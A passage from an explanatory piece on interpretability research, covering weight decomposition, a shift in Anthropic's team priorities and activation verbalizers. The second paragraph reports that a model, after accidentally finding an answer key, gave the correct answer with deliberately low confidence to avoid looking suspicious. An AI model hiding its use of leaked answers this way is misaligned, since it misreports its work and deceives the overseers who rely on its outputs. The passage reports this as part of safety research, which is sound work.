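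Some of that research has continued in 2026. Gao had listed methods that split weights into simple pieces among the promising directions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have since applied one to a language model. But the large companies have mostly moved away from such research. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also shifted from fully decomposing models towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include recent misbehaviour that needs investigating and a worry that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down, both of which would remain even if the team had a complete list of what its models know.

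Researchers can now also query a model without separating its facts from its processing. An activation verbalizer is a second model that learns to describe the first one's internal activations in plain English. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had accidentally found an answer key. The description showed Mythos deciding to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. But the verbalizer is also a black box, and it tends to guess rather than indicate uncertainty.
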